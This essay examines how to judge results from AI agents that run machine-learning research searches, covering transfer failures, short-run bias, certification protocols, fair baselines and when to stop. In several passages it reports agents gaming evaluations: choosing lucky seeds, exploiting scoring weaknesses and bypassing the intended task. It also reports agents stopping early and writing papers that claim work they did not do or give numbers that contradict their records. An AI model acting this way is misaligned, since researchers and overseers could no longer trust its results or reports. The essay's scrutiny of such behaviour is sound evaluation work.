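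A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches a student trained on true labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 1 is not a proven maximum, because a better training method might beat the student trained on true labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared findings and code. The comparison is not quite even, since the agents could invent new methods.

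The agents could also submit predictions for scoring any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. Some agents selected lucky random seeds or exploited weaknesses in the evaluation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the team disqualified the entries in which it caught agents gaming the tasks.

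The 0.97 came from a team in which each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internals. A second team of nine had no assigned directions, and its agents soon concentrated on a few ideas, especially self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. Other systems narrow in the same way. The second team improved more slowly and finished at almost three times the researchers' 0.23. In smaller trials during development, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas written in advance.

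### From chat to mathematics, code and production

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' ideas on tasks that were not used in the search, which involved judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct. They allowed the hyperparameters to be retuned but kept the methods the same. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This idea relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

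The best idea carried over to both tasks. It closed 0.97 of the gap on chat, which made the problem look nearly solved, but only 0.47 on code. The code score was still about twice that of the best method the researchers had tuned. Agent searches on code don't provide a fair reference solution, because the agents found ways to solve the task without learning from the teacher.

The production test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's own training infrastructure and a different set of chat preferences. The idea was to estimate how reliable each of the teacher's labels was, and to correct doubtful ones using the strong model's own preferences. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original setting. In production it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (The summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it only as one of the best.)

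Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect this was their own fault, because they had asked the model to answer "A" or "B" immediately and had not tried letting it reason first. The model, data and infrastructure all changed at once, so one failed trial can't show which change mattered. But a method that depends on clear preferences from the strong model will fail wherever the model doesn't have them, however well the method scored before.

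### Searching in several settings at once

A follow-up with a newer model had more success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together. On each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method closed, and they combined the shares with a geometric mean:

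combined score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent scored by the geometric mean therefore can't succeed by fitting one benchmark and ignoring the others.

For all ten behaviours, the winning method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Methods that did well on this hidden benchmark also helped models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. These tests show only that the methods improved on an untrained model. A search on the larger models might have found a much better method.

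The winning methods may also have damaged other abilities. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was small enough to pass the check, but the loss is probably real because it occurred with every method.

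In a follow-up study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with an idea from an experienced researcher and let 30 others choose their own. The two groups did about equally well, so the benefit of assigned directions in the earlier study may depend on the model or the task. Every run in the follow-up also began with a survey of the literature, which may have supplied enough directions already.

Another way to deal with poor transfer is to search directly in the setting that matters. In the same project, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the best data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Although this result comes from a production-grade model, it doesn't test transfer, because the search and the final score used the same auditing tool.

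### Why a small or short experiment can pick a different winner

Loops usually search with small models and short runs because these are cheap. A short time limit favours not only smaller networks but any candidate that learns fast at first. Suppose a candidate's loss after T minutes of training is

loss = E + c/T

where E is the level it eventually approaches and c is large for a slow learner. Candidate A has E = 0.96 and c = 0.2, while B has E = 0.92 and c = 0.8. After five minutes, A leads by 1.00 to 1.08. The curves cross at 15 minutes, and after an hour B leads by 0.933 to 0.963. A five-minute loop would discard B, and more measurements at five minutes would only make the loop more confident in A.

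*Auto-Research Arena* reports a similar result. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra and trained each candidate program for ten minutes, with goals that included reaching a fixed quality in less time or with less text. The researchers then trained six of the resulting programs and the original program for an hour each. One of the six reached 0.9593 bits per byte after 30 minutes, while the original took about 48 minutes. After 60 minutes, however, the original was at 0.9295 and all six were worse, at 0.9365 to 0.9765.

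Much of the reversal came from the learning rate, which the new programs reduced on a schedule suited to short runs. In one program, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, so training could no longer change the model, and its result was 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes. A longer schedule might have kept that program ahead.

The ideas in these programs held up better than the programs themselves. A new search adapted ideas from a collection of the agents' discoveries, trained its candidates for an hour, and reached 0.9112 with a model the same size as the original. This result doesn't show how much the old ideas contributed and how much came from searching again with longer runs.

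Model size can also reverse the effect of a change. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, an agent first designed an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters for CIFAR-10, which has ten image categories. It then moved to 22 million parameters and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Three training choices helped in one setting and hurt in the other. The table gives their effect on accuracy in percentage points.

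| Change | Small model, CIFAR-10 | Larger model, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on blends of two images | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Make the training labels less certain | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Stop skipping layers at random during training | +0.46 | −0.60 |

Blending images, softening labels and skipping layers all make it harder for a network to memorize its training images. A small network may have little capacity to memorize, so these measures mostly hinder it, while a larger one can benefit from them. But the dataset and parts of the training procedure changed along with the network's size, and the smallest effects could be noise. The agent carried its old settings over to the larger model. After a person told it to retune, it needed several experiments to correct them.

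A comparison can also go wrong because every candidate gets the same training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) examines this practice in choosing training data for language models. The same settings may suit one dataset better than another, and developers would normally tune them again for the full-size model. Across 23 ways of preparing data, training the small models with lower learning rates made the resulting ranking of datasets agree much better with the ranking from large, fully tuned models.

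Small experiments often correctly indicate what will work at larger scales. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent used a small GPT-2 model to find rules for selecting training text, and the rules also worked at several larger model sizes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case where developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. It also points out that small runs alone can't establish whether such a prediction will hold, so larger runs are needed to check it.

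Even when the ranking changes, the loss in score may be tiny. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares seven recipes for selecting training examples, found with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested again with a 7-billion-parameter one. Of the 21 possible pairs of recipes, 17 kept their order. The best recipe at the smaller size came second at the larger one, scoring 51.90 to the leader's 51.92. The third-placed recipe dropped to fifth, 2.7 points behind the leader.

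## What evidence each claim about a search result needs

A recipe that comes first with a small model and second with a larger one may be a real improvement without being the best recipe at either size. The table lists five claims people make about the winner of a search, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each needs.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The improvement is real | Repeated measurements of the winner and the starting point, on data that played no part in the search, under rules fixed in advance |
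| It holds in the intended setting | A test with the data, model size, training time and machine that people will actually use |
| It beats the known alternatives | A comparison that gives every alternative the same tuning |
| Further search is unlikely to improve it much | Several independent searches with similar results, preferably with different models and methods, and no better reference solution |
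| It is the best achievable | A certificate of optimality for a stated search space and stated conditions |

A stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. A script that is provably the best for five minutes of training may still be worse than another script after an hour.

### A minimum gain, fixed in advance

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discovery Certification Protocol, a three-gate procedure for checking results from AI research agents. Gate 1 tests whether an improvement is real and large enough to be useful.

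Before the search starts, the researchers register the task, the model, the budget, the baseline, the stopping rule, the rule for choosing the winner and the statistical analysis. They also set δ, the smallest gain that would be useful. When the search ends, the agent commits to one candidate. Only then does an evaluator reveal how the candidate and the baseline score on sealed data, which the agent has never seen. The candidate passes if

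lower confidence bound on (winner's score − baseline's score) ≥ δ

A lower confidence bound is a cautious estimate of the gain. A 95% bound comes from a method that overestimates the true gain at most 5% of the time.

Suppose one training run has noise of 0.001 bits per byte, δ is 0.002, and the winner beats the baseline by 0.003 on average. With two runs of each script, the 95% lower bound on the gain is 0.0014, so the winner fails because the bound is below δ. With 12 runs of each and the same average gain, the bound rises to 0.0023 and the winner passes.

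A researcher who chose δ after seeing the gain could always pick a value that the winner would pass. The protocol also counts every audit that starts, including unfinished ones, against a fixed allowance for errors. Without that rule, someone could audit 20 worthless results, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, and have a 64% chance of at least one pass to report.

All of a search's apparent progress can disappear when its result is measured again. METR (2026) ran six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the baseline when METR ran them again. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept gains of about 1.5% and 1%.

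Even a reproducible gain may not be useful in the intended setting. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two models' changes and would have accepted those responsible for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. It saved time but was fitted too closely to that target. The maintainer also thought the hyperparameter changes were less likely to help with other models, but only a transfer test could show whether that is true.

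### Could the agent have done it without experiments?

Gates 2 and 3 of the protocol examine how the agent reached its result. The loop may have contributed little to a high score if the model could have written an equally good candidate without running any experiments.

In Gate 2, fresh agents get the same model, tools, budget and starting information as the original agent, plus every web page it read. They do not get its log or any new measurements. The claim fails if any fresh agent, using any method, produces a valid candidate that scores within a small tolerance of the winner.

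If none succeeds, the number of attempts limits how likely success could be. As with random draws, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one succeeds. Setting this equal to a chosen error rate α gives an upper bound on p:

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

If 96 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 4.7% at α = 0.01, just under the 5% that Ning and colleagues allowed. The test can still miss a rare route. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 38% chance that all 96 fail.

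Gate 3, which is optional, starts pairs of agents from the same saved point in the search. One agent in each pair receives true results, and the other receives neutral messages without measurements. If the agents with true results do clearly better, the feedback helped. A separate check compares two kinds of neutral message to make sure the wording makes little difference.

Ning and colleagues tried the protocol with DeepSeek models. In one case, an agent chose database indexes that reduced the work of answering queries by 88.55%, and the result passed all three gates. In another, a fresh agent found two other valid solutions to a packing problem, so the claim failed.

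A third case shows why it matters what information the fresh agents lack. The task was to fill in a table of how well 16 versions of a prediction program worked on data about yacht hulls. The original agent started with two of the values, measured eight and predicted six, for a score of 0.7677. None of the 96 fresh agents scored above 0.4641, which is not surprising because they could not take measurements and had to predict 14 values. Even among 30 new agents that could take measurements, only nine came close enough to the original score to count as repeating the result.

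The yacht result passed Gates 1 and 2, but its regret was about 0.23 because a completely correct table would have scored 1. Despite its name, the protocol does not certify that a result is optimal. Ning and colleagues also ran these audits themselves, and their rules require an independent authority for a formal certificate.

### Equal tuning for the alternatives

The inventor of a new training method has usually tried many settings for it, while the method it replaces may still have its default settings. Suppose two optimizers are equally good, and each one's loss varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 0.010. The best of 50 settings for one optimizer will have a loss about 0.022 lower, on average, than a single typical setting for the other. This difference is real and will persist however many times the runs are repeated, but it comes from the tuning, not the optimizer.

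Claims of faster training are especially sensitive to how well the old method is tuned. The speed-up is the number of steps the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the new one needs. If the old method takes 10,000 steps and the new one 5,000, the speed-up is 2. If better tuning would reduce the old method's steps to 6,000, the speed-up is only 1.2.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) examined claims that rival optimizers train language models faster than the standard one. Many of the claimed speed-ups shrank when both the standard optimizer and its rivals were carefully tuned.

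Tuning methods equally means giving each its own search, because a learning rate that suits one optimizer may be poor for another. The searches need the same number of trials, equally sensible ranges and the same rule for choosing the winner. Ning and colleagues point out that separate implementations of one idea can rank differently, so a single weak implementation is not a fair test of an alternative.

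The record and the baseline must also meet the same standard of proof. The speedrun has another track that counts training steps instead of time, and its leaderboard accepted a tuned baseline at 3,250 steps. Under Prime Intellect's stricter rules, the same baseline needed 3,290. Comparing a record measured under the looser rules with the stricter baseline would overstate the improvement by 40 steps.

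When researchers find a recipe through a search of 700 experiments, running an equally large search for every alternative may be impractical. They can still make the narrower claim that the new recipe beats the published versions of the alternatives.

### The chance that one more run sets a new best

Suppose a researcher has run the same search n times, with the same model, instructions and budget, and without letting the agents share notes. The researcher then runs it once more. Before anyone sees the scores, nothing distinguishes the last run from the others, so each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. If there are no ties,

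chance that the next run sets a new best = 1/(n + 1)

After eight runs, the chance that the next run beats the best so far is 1 in 9, or about 11%. It takes 19 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. More generally, the chance that at least one of k further runs beats the best of the first n is k/(n + k), so after eight runs, another eight have a 50% chance of producing a new best.

The rule applies to whole searches and not to the experiments within one loop, because each of those builds on the earlier ones. It also doesn't apply if the ninth run uses a newer model or starts from the best result of the first eight. Ties make a new best less likely, for example when several runs have already reached the highest possible score.

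The formula does not give the size of the improvement, which has to be estimated from the spread between runs. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If the results follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 48 steps. A fourth run would then improve the expected best result by about 9 steps, and a ninth by about 3. On a task where most runs fail and a few do extremely well, the average improvement could be much larger.

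A 1-in-9 chance also leaves out any region that the agent never proposes. It refers to another run of the same kind, and a different search method or model may do far better, as fork-and-flush did on Cai and colleagues' ordering task.

A very large search can also stop well short of the best achievable result. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs on the step-counting track. Opus set a record of 2,930 steps, beating the best human result of 2,990. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 2,726 in a later Prime Intellect test, and human researchers had claimed a record of 2,600, which was awaiting review.

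### Why an agent's decision to stop is weak evidence

An agent may stop because it has run out of useful things to try or because it tends to stop early. METR had to prompt its speedrun agents to continue because they "often declare completion early when they haven't tried very hard".

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports how much of their resources agents left unused. Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each, $3,000 in credit for model calls and separate GPU credit. Both agents used less than half of the model credit. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

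The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance, so they had no reason from these reviews to think they had finished. They mostly responded by adding caveats. The original papers' authors then rejected both results, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the test covered only two questions. But a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, showed nearly all the same weaknesses.

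Newer models have not solved the problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 research directions, most of them from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. The agents had no time limit, but in early trials they often stopped before finishing their work, so the researchers restarted them up to five times. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check most often, on 11 of 15 papers, although the automated judge was also GPT-6 Astra.

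Agents also differ in how long they take. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Claude Code took an average of 13.0 hours per paper, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. Some of this difference may reflect how fast each agent works.

An early stop doesn't prove that more resources would have helped. When the same study gave Codex much faster GPUs, Codex's average review score fell slightly. The agent's decision to stop is therefore poor evidence of whether a better result can be found, and a researcher who wants to know has to restart the search or try another method.

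### What a search report should disclose

Readers can judge these claims only if they know how the search was done. A report should include:

- the search space, meaning what the agent could change and what stayed fixed
- the budget, including computing time, the cost of the language model and any searches that the researchers abandoned
- every trial and its score, with the failures and crashes
- the random seeds, the number of repeats and the size of the noise
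- the language model's name and version
- all human help, such as hints, bug fixes and prompts to keep going

*AutoScientists* (2026) gives many of these details for a search in which nine Claude Sonnet agents worked on autoresearch's training task. They ran 75 experiments in about 6.4 hours on one H100 and kept seven improvements. The noise, estimated from seven pairs of runs, was 0.001 bits per byte.

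These figures let a reader check the individual changes as well as the total improvement. Halving the batch size accounts for 0.0090 of the total 0.017. The other six changes contributed about 0.0013 each on average, which is close to the noise. The total is far too large to be luck, but some of those six changes may have contributed nothing.

The starting and final scores, 0.998 and 0.97769, differ by 0.020, not the reported 0.017. The smaller figure may come from a second measurement of the starting script. A report should specify which baseline it uses.

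Which model the agent uses matters partly because the model's training data may include the answer. When METR started agents from an old speedrun record, it found that the training data had contaminated the test. An agent that remembers later records can make quick progress without discovering anything.

### The five claims and the 1.80-hour record

Karpathy's nanochat record has strong evidence for the weaker claims. The leaderboard had already fixed the machine and the CORE score to beat, 0.2565, and his five runs averaged 0.2690. If the runs varied as much as the seven behind the previous record, a 99% lower confidence bound on their average is about 0.262, which is above the threshold.

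The previous record is less secure because its average of 0.2571 is so close to the threshold that a 95% lower bound falls below it. The older recipe may need more than 2.02 hours to beat GPT-2 reliably, in which case the agent's changes saved more than the reported 11%.

The improvement found by searching at 12 layers also held at 24, the leaderboard's setting. But nanochat is meant to produce a series of models, and its rules require that changes also work at other depths. The record's notes give results only for 24 layers.

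The 1.80-hour result beat every earlier entry on the leaderboard. Those entries had not gone through 700 experiments of automated tuning, so the result does not show that the new design would still win if they were tuned the same way.

There was little reason to think further search would fail. Karpathy reported one search, and by the 1/(n + 1) rule a second like it would have had an even chance of doing better. He also wrote in his notes on the previous record that shuffling the training data gave slightly better results, and that the default order was an unlucky one.

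A better result came five days after the 1.80-hour entry. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the project, lists a record of 1.65 hours from 14 March 2026, which was still the latest in that summary on 21 June. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* gives the 1.65-hour record's CORE score as 0.2626 and credits autoresearch with this record too.

The new record used the same kind of machine and the same threshold, so 1.80 hours was not the best achievable under the leaderboard's rules. Its regret was at least 0.15 hours, or nine minutes. According to Apidog, the gain came from improving two parts of the network, one that mixes in information from the previous token and one that subtracts some of what the middle layers computed. An agent that can edit the architecture could have tried both changes in the earlier search, so the better recipe was probably within that search's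 space.

Results can be compared only if they were achieved under the same rules. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a new best result for training on a fixed budget, which is a different measure from the time needed to match GPT-2. The record of 1.65 hours has not been proven to be the best achievable either.

### Whether to keep searching

One might object that optimality seldom matters in practice. Someone who trains nanochat models can save time with the 1.80-hour recipe whether or not a faster one exists, and demanding proof that nothing better exists would only delay that gain.

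For most uses this is right, and the sensible question is whether the next stretch of search is worth its cost. A simple rule is to continue while

expected further gain × value of each unit of gain > cost of the further search

*nanochat* lists a price of $24 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, so reducing training from 2.02 to 1.80 hours saves about $5.30 per model. If the two-day search used one such machine, it cost about $1,150, not counting the language model, and would pay for itself after about 220 training runs. A hobbyist who trains one model would lose money by running the search but can use the published recipe for free.

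The same percentage saving is worth more on a more expensive training run. METR estimates that a 1% improvement on the speedrun takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. If that improvement also saves 1% of the cost of a $10 million training run, it is worth $100,000.

METR also compared this human rate with what agents achieved for the same money, including the cost of their experiments. Opus 4.8 kept pace with human researchers up to about $3,300. Over a full budget of up to $10,000 it gained about 1.5%, so the last $6,700 added only about 0.2%. At METR's estimated rate, the same amount spent on human work would have added about 2.7%. Someone with these figures would switch from the agent to human researchers early on, even without knowing the best achievable time.

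The switching point is uncertain because the cost of human progress is hard to estimate. Opus 4.8 keeps pace with humans only up to $120 of spending if a 1% improvement by humans costs $1,000, but up to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR also thinks its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

The expected gain is hard to estimate because the regret is unknown. A flat curve suggests that more of the same search will bring little improvement, but a new dataset cut nanochat's time by more than a quarter after Karpathy had tried several others without success. If even a small gain would be valuable, it can make sense to stop one search and use the rest of the budget on a different model, method or search space.
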